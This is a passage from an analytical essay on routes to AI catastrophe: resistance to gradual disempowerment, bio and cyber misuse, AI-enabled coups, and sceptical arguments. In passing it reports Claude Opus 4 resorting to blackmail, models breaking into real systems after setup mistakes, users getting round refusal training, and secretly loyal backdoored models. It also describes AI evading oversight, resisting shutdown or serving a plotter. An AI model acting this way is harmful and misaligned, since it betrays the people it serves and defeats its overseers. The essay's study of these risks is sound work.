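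### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of brake. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, who in his view include only feedback that reinforces the danger and omit the conflict and resistance that could slow or reverse it.

Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European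 Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

His term "social singularity" refers to a sudden change in society caused by *expecting* advanced AI, perhaps before anybody has built it. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of disempowerment could instead frighten people into preventing it.

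Jedlička is right that these scenarios contain little about how people organise, but they do include resistance. The disagreement is about whether it would work. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, and expects some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's scenario, citizens demand a shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and think that AI surveillance and policing could defeat both. Kasirzadeh includes riots, temporary recoveries, and governments that respond to resistance against surveillance by adding more of it.

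The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance works mainly when somebody needs the people who are resisting. The Luddites lost, but factories still needed workers, and those workers could strike later. In the imaginary democracy above, a strike after 25 years does only a quarter of the damage it would have done at the start, so even enormous anger might achieve very little if it comes late.

That reply doesn't deal with early resistance, which is where Jedlička's case is strongest. People are already objecting to AI while employers, governments and armies still depend on them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) offers one reason their objections may not be enough. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changes the culture, people may never feel they have lost anything. This may be true of taste and opinion, but it is less convincing about a lost job or a camera on every corner. It is also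 hard to test, because contented people would count as evidence for it.

Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. Serious unrest is the kind of shock that triggers Christiano's "bang" and contributes to the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Jedlička's critique is therefore a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Much depends on whether a country that slowed down could avoid falling behind the others.

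## The view that AI could let a few people cause a catastrophe

An AI system with no hidden aims of its own could still be dangerous if it did exactly what its user wanted and the user wanted mass murder or a dictatorship. Today a terrorist needs help from people with rare skills, and a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials. On this view, AI could replace those helpers and let a few people cause a catastrophe that would now require many.

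On this view, a few people could use AI to cause a catastrophe in two ways. The first is misuse, in which an individual or small group with little skill gets a model's help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second is a seizure of power, in which people who already run a company, an army or a state use AI to replace the staff and soldiers who might refuse their orders.

### Why the wish and the skill rarely meet

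Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people who have one may be less likely to have the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill millions of strangers, and the angry loners who do usually lack the training.

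Amodei discusses some exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei thinks was beyond even their abilities.

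He fears that AI will separate ability from character. A model could guide an average person through a difficult project for weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone whose computer keeps crashing.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 6 billion adults would like to kill millions of people, and that one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.6. If the wish is ten times rarer among the skilled, the number falls to 0.06. If AI then gives the skill to one adult in 100, whatever their character, the number rises to 60, a thousand times higher, though nobody has become more malicious. Other obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, would stop many of these people, but the share who get past them would have to fall a thousandfold to bring the risk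 back to where it started.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people would use this ability even if they had it. A contagious disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work might also take more patience than a disturbed person has. Amodei replies that motives change and that ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, will put in the time. He would bet that no attack would come immediately after the ability became widespread, but he sees a serious risk that one would come over a few years, with millions of people able to attempt it.

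He adds that the motive "only has to materialize once". That is enough for an attempt, but a catastrophe also requires the attempt to succeed, and a beginner's first try at something this hard would usually fail.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the worry in more general terms in 2019. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts more than a decade.

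"By default" means the world stays in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

In one of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", physics is different and anyone can build a nuclear weapon from cheap, common materials. The locks, codes and two-person rules that nuclear states rely on would offer no protection against an attacker with no chain of command. Real nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Amodei quotes, warned some 25 years ago that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might need neither.

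The hypothesis doesn't imply that our world has reached that level, or that AI will take it there. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that Bostrom never claims this, and doubted the common belief that small groups are becoming more destructive. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking.

That is a fair demand, but past deaths would give poor warning of a sudden change. If the world were about to discover easy nukes, the figures would look fine until the first explosion. So the data can't rule the hypothesis out, and the case for it has to come from evidence about particular technologies.

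Bostrom thinks stabilising a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. But a state that watched everyone closely enough to catch every lone terrorist would also be very well placed to crush its opponents, so his remedy for misuse could make it easier to seize power.

### Help with a biological attack

Amodei is most worried about biology because a disease can spread by itself. An attacker would need suppliers to sell the materials and a company either to provide a model that helps or to publish one that others can alter.

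Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round that training. Anthropic therefore also runs a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. For some of its models, this program has accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running them. No law requires companies to keep such programs, and Amodei worries that competitors will drop them to save money. Companies that make DNA to order are also an unreliable check. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

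People disagree about how much AI helps. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thinks models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through the whole process.

A randomised trial of models from the same period was less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of its kind, in which novices attempted complex but legitimate tasks in a real laboratory, with or without access to AI models. Access to AI did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Further analysis suggested that AI helped novices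 to get started and to progress further.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and video can show these better than text.

Studies done only on computers can't measure laboratory skills. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, typically one each. A novice who does well on such tasks has learned to find and use information, but may still ruin samples in the laboratory. The team behind the laboratory trial similarly argues that benchmarks, which often consist of questions written by experts, may exaggerate how much AI helps untrained people.

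This difference may also explain why Anthropic's figures look worse than the trial's. A model could double someone's chances at several steps and still not get them through every step. If a project has six steps and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each one (again, invented numbers), doubling each chance raises the chance of finishing 64-fold, but only from one in a million to about one in 16,000.

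But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. It is decent evidence that practical skill was still an obstacle then, but we can't infer much from it about how long that will last.

Even if an attacker released a pathogen, doctors would have to miss it or fail to contain it before it could kill millions. Amodei wants better monitoring, air purification and faster vaccines, but expects only limited help from them because a disease spreads without anyone organising it, while a response needs huge numbers of people to act quickly. Whether a pathogen could cause extinction is a separate and much harder question.

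### Help with a cyberattack

The evidence about hacking is much better, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anybody. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

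AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It had stronger security and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no weakness planted for the models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the outcome, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

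| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

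The test network was still an easier target than a well-run company's network. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was watching the network for intruders. One standard protection was turned off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations depend on.

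AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But a beginner who can have a model do the whole job for $168 needs little coaching, so the result is more directly relevant to Amodei's worry than the biology studies are.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk. It gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation that includes work on real software and hardware, suggests that hard targets remain. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, "elite".

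OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop attackers from using such a model, but they help less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and AISI found a narrower gap in 2026. At that pace, a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra could be freely available by the autumn of 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

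### What real attackers have done so far

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used such tools.

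The same warning contains the best argument against alarm. The weaknesses that attackers were exploiting were not new, and *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that ordinary good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human ones, but they were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

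That reassurance is limited because the agency can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and people notice the noisy ones. It also said that future tools might be quieter. Basic security practices can prevent attacks only if organisations follow them, and many don't, leaving old passwords and forgotten accounts in place. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and the models still got in, though there were no defenders to stop them.

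Defenders also gain from AI. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Major suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Each fix removes an opening for attackers if people install it.

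But the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, and says defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A company that lets an unreliable agent change its systems may cause the breakdown it was trying to prevent, while an attacker loses very little if an agent breaks something.

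Even a very successful intrusion would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, and that defences have a better chance of keeping up with them. To cause millions of deaths, attackers would probably have to cut off power, water or medical care in many places and keep repair crews from restoring them. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, but engineers know how to handle the emergency that an attack on one power company would cause.

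Most attackers don't want to go that far. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change their basic goals. Criminals who want a ransom need a victim who can still pay it. A state might attack infrastructure during a war, but it would be putting its own country at risk. The people to worry about are therefore the few who want destruction for its own sake.

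### Seizing power without helpers

Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about AI in the hands of those who already have power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes would-be rulers such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Coups have always needed accomplices, and each accomplice can refuse, leak the plan or demand a share of power. AI could remove the need for many of them.

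| Whom a coup has needed | What might replace them | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Drones and robots that obey one leader | Human forces, or machines built to refuse unlawful orders |
| Planners, spies and hackers | AI systems that only the plotters can use | Rivals and public bodies with systems as good |
| Engineers who build the AI | AI that does the company's research | Outside auditors, and staff who can still inspect the work |
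| Officials who run the state | AI that handles routine government | Courts, a legislature and a public that won't cooperate |

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. The simplest is for AI to be openly loyal to the person in charge. A president could order the military to build an automated force that obeys the president rather than the law, and might justify it by citing efficiency or national security.

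A second way is to build a secret loyalty into an AI model. A company's head, or a few people with access to training, could make a model that seems to serve everyone but would side with them in a crisis. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army that bought the company's systems would also get the hidden loyalty. This would take very few people, but they would have to hide it from colleagues and testers for years. They also couldn't rehearse a coup, so the plan would have to work the first time.

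The third is exclusive access. If one AI project got far ahead of the others, or a few people within it kept the best systems to themselves, they might have better strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone who could oppose them. Rival companies close behind would be a check on this, unless their leaders were part of the plot.

The motives are much more ordinary than a terrorist's. Many leaders have wanted to stay in office after losing an election or to escape prosecution, and a company head might believe that a rival would do worse. Amodei's observation about skill and malice is little reassurance here, because ambition and ability often go together, and a leader who wants power already has the money, staff and legal authority to start preparing.

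But preparation still depends on people, because today's armies and governments can't run without them. Plotters would first have to persuade officers to accept machines in place of troops, legislators to pay for the machines and engineers to deliver them. All of those people could refuse if they recognised what was happening. They might not recognise it if each change seemed as sensible as the police chief's use of AI did in the imaginary democracy. Most of the preparation could therefore happen through gradual disempowerment, before anyone began to plot.

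No experiment has tested an AI-enabled coup the way AISI tested hacking. The case is based on the history of coups and expectations about future AI, particularly robots that can replace soldiers in large numbers. It is weakest on timing, because nobody knows how much of an army AI would have to replace before the remaining soldiers no longer mattered.

A coup in one country also isn't a global catastrophe unless it leads to mass killing or spreads. Amodei fears a worldwide dictatorship. He says that if only one country had such AI, its fight against everyone else would be like humans fighting mice. But some of the other countries would have nuclear weapons, so even a dictator with a perfect drone army would have to find a way to disable them or risk a nuclear war.

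The two pathways also have opposite implications for who should have access to powerful AI. Limiting the best models to a few trusted people makes a terrorist's work harder, but gives those people the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Sharing the models widely would make a coup harder, but more angry loners would then have the help they need to carry out an attack.

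## The view that AI catastrophe is unlikely

Many sceptics expect AI to change a great deal but doubt that it will become very powerful before people have adapted to it. People who fear an AI takeover, or the use of AI by terrorists or plotters, mostly assume that it will. Other sceptics argue that killing every human would be extraordinarily hard, even for an AI that was trying to. Some also complain that AI companies exaggerate the danger because this serves their interests.

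### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument about timing comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, and they reject treating it as a separate species that may soon outthink us. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

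Narayanan and Kapoor's case starts with how slowly technologies spread. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method (such as the large language model) from the products built with it, their first users, and the long period in which organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged the buildings around the motors. A model that does well in tests may also make a poor product. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

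Slow adoption gives people time to notice trouble. A power company would try an AI system on minor work before trusting it with the grid, and a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at the minor work first. Narayanan and Kapoor use this point against a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips turns the Earth into paper clip factories.

They also think people can control AI without giving it the right aims. A company can limit what a system has access to, record what it does, require a person's approval for risky steps and keep a way to switch it off, much as firms already protect themselves against careless or dishonest employees. They put more faith in later defences against misuse, such as email filters, than in the model itself, because a model that helps write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. As AI takes over more tasks,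 they expect more human jobs to consist of supervising it.

They offer all this as the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they consider possible. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, so he didn't expect one in the median future either. A reader could therefore agree with nearly everything in the essay and still worry about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### What 2026 has tested

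This thesis is about AI's effects on the world, which can change slowly even while models improve very quickly, so rapid progress in AI doesn't refute it by itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned readers who had accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it.

Software is the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan recalls that many people expected engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point, and they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. So the effects have been slow, as he and Kapoor predicted, and the mixed evidence on jobs is compatible with that. But adoption was fast, since companies handed over most of their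 coding within a few years, while factories took decades to adapt to electric motors.

Narayanan made this comparison in response to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its work AI now does. He warns that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, that doing so needn't speed up progress, and that faster progress needn't lead to an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI can take over any task somebody can specify, but that people will still do the work between those tasks, which is essential and hard to write down. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen that slowdown if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

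METR's November assessment of Anthropic counts against part of that argument, because automating tasks seems to have sped up progress at that company. Narayanan can reply that METR measured well-specified tasks, where he expects AI to do best, and that people were still leading the research. The human bottleneck he describes remains, but it did not prevent the pace of progress from doubling.

The past year's evidence is less favorable to the argument about control. Setup mistakes left Claude models connected to the internet before they broke into real systems, and gave GPT-6 Astra extra access to Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. Specialists in AI risk made these mistakes, which were lapses in the ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A properly isolated network might well have stopped the Claude models whatever their aims were, so the incidents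 don't refute the case for such precautions, but they do suggest that people don't apply them reliably.

It is too early to judge their expectation that AI will often help defenders more than attackers, because the evidence from Britain's cybersecurity agency is mixed.

Narayanan has also become more explicit about what could prove him wrong. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that keeps improving itself. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he thinks people could lose control through a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without them, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power.

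This is a major concession because *AI 2027* is mostly about that loop, and a framework that sets the loop aside can't reassure anyone who expects it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects more broadly that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not the same kind of thing as electricity. Even so, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about jobs in 2035.

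People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate AI research, that this will produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each belief combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed. Narayanan's strongest evidence is about speed, and it gives much less reason to doubt the direction.

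Doubts about an intelligence explosion also don't rule out misuse. By November, the economics blogger Noah Smith had come to doubt that the explosion was the right thing to argue about, as he explains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). A criminal with a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't need a superintelligence to do harm.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

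*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to disprove it by describing such a scenario. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

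The RAND team examined nuclear war first. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the three routes they considered: a government might put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The team judged that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that the first and third routes could change that.

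Even so, they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states have just over 12,000 warheads. If all of them exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and they are too few to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer expects that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

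The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To get 8.2 billion people down to 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of them. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but it could kill only the people it infected. If 1% of humanity stayed isolated, 82 million people would survive. The AI would have to hunt down the survivors while the power stations and data centres it relied on were losing their staff. The team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

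Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the report's hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it. Somebody would have to build and run an enormous chemical industry without the rest of the world noticing or stopping it.

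The team concluded from these cases that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain.

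Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the judgement in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that today's systems can't cause a loss of control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real systems. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that at least the ability to gain access is improving quickly.

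Considering each weapon separately may also overstate how hard it would be to cause extinction. The RAND team acknowledged that a less lethal pathogen could be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres, and that a small, weakened population might not survive the next natural disaster.

### An AI with no deadline

In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND's researchers chose. That is true, but the same objection applies to any list, and the reply contains no fourth method.

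Its stronger objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI could similarly take control by showing enough force to make resistance look pointless, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A comment below the post says that the AI would be in no hurry and would have billions of years.

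This changes what the four requirements amount to.

| RAND's requirement | Why it matters in a sudden attack | If the AI already had lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None of the three disasters would kill everyone by accident | Still needed, unless people died as a side effect of something else |
| Control of key physical systems | It has to launch weapons or run chemical plants | It would probably have this already |
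| The ability to persuade or deceive people | It needs helpers, and others would try to stop it | Much less important, since nobody could stop it |
| A way to run without human maintainers | Power and data centres fail as people die | It could keep people working until robots replaced them |

So most of the difficulty shifts from killing people to taking over, which the RAND team didn't study. The first requirement may not always hold either, since the automated companies in Critch's scenario use up people's oxygen without aiming to kill anyone.

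The Dutch example is less helpful for judging whether control would last. The German army had already been fighting in the country for four days, so the bombing alone did not bring about the surrender. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI that controlled one country, or even most countries, would have a deadline after all if someone who could defeat it remained.

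A simpler reply to RAND is that a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 8 billion dead, yet it would not count as extinction under the team's test. Neither would the nuclear scenario, which Vermeer himself calls "cataclysmic". His finding is a good reason to doubt confident claims of extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares should answer it. But it has little bearing on the chance of a disaster that kills many millions.

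Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a *Lancet* study from October that lists malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century but describes the likelihood of each as low.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

By September 2026 several AI executives had endorsed slowing down AI development, and some critics questioned their motives. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne. He dismissed the doomsday arguments as unsound "sci-fi" and said they appeal to the leading laboratories because they help with recruitment. Others suspected that the companies were trying to make their work look important.

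There is some reason to suspect that AI firms' warnings serve as marketing. A firm that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors and recruits. The warnings can also be vague. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

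But Coxon's resignation also counts against the theory, since he gave up a job at one of the companies that supposedly profit from his fears. Bostrom was writing about the motives of superintelligent machines in 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build such machines at all. Anthropic's own conduct doesn't fit the theory very well either. A company trying to spread alarm would be unlikely to play down the acceleration of its research, but Anthropic's public statement in August made it sound smaller than its private report did.

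The charge is most useful for deciding whose evidence to trust. Outsiders should discount a company's claims about its own models, including reassuring ones, when nobody else can check them. The UK AI Security Institute has no model to sell, so the charge has little bearing on its test results. Guerrero-Saade himself sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and evidently remains skeptical. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, share his suspicion of the executives but still conclude that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

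### Which steps divide the two sides

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used three AI models to extract arguments about AI's risks from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers used the models to compare these conclusions in pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory and traced each contradiction to its "root" disagreements, which are those that settling another disagreement wouldn't resolve.

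| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share of the premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The guests talked about facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them much less often than that would suggest. Values weren't the main source of disagreement either, since everyone already agreed that extinction would be bad.

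Koçak and colleagues compared the views of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI the way filters block spam. He also expects new methods to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. The comparison found that the two agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage done by a bad one, and whether the long history of countermeasures applies to a failure that nobody can undo.

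The two conclusions may be less opposed than the method makes them appear. Someone could accept that no one can guarantee permanent safety and still think the risk is manageable, as most people do about nuclear weapons. The sample is also limited to one podcast's guests and the reasons they gave in public. Still, two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

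Koçak and colleagues describe the main division among all the guests as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to think that AI does what its makers design it to do. Some argue that it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, and others see no credible path to superintelligence soon. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people.

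Recent evidence favours the pessimists on part of this, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail although nobody designed it to. Its developer later trained the behaviour away, so the optimists are right that design can correct undesigned behaviour, at least in models this weak. METR's finding makes it a little harder to believe that capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. It is much harder to study whether people could recover from a serious failure, because researchers can't safely stage one.

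## Would people refuse to take part, and could AI replace them?

The argument that one person could not start a nuclear war alone depends heavily on someone in the chain of command refusing the order. Nobody knows how likely that is. According to the US Department of Defense, no missile crew has ever received an order to fire a live nuclear-armed Minuteman III, the American silo missile, at an enemy. The evidence comes instead from surveys, simulations and a few episodes in which officers or officials worried about the president's power to give such an order.

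### What service members say they would do

In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran two surveys that asked about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. In a poll of 818 active-duty troops, 69% of those who saw this question first said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. The researchers reported these results in The Conversation.

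The other survey covered 750 veterans and serving personnel. Only 44% said they would comply, while 42% said they would refuse and 14% chose "other", according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*.

The "other" answers explain some of the gap. If everyone who chose that option eventually complied, the total would be 58%, close to the lower figure for the active-duty troops. Some of these respondents wrote that their decision would depend on whether an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon against the United States, or whether they trusted the president's motives. Veterans may also find it easier to say no, since most of them will never have to act on their answer.

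Timing probably explains less. The second survey ran while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and support for the president's sole authority fell by 10 percentage points during the survey. But the poll of active-duty troops overlapped with much of the same crisis.

The 13-point drop within that poll is more informative than the gap between the surveys, because it came from asking people to think about unlawful orders first. A crew with a real launch order would have a checklist and a few minutes, and nobody would first ask them about the law, so 69% is the better guide to a sudden order, at least for these troops. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", so most of those willing to bomb the city apparently thought they would refuse some other orders.

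These are all answers to a hypothetical question. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey.

### How refusals would affect a launch

Neither survey examined missile crews separately. The survey question also names a civilian city, while a real launch message identifies a war plan and contains no information about the people who live near the targets.

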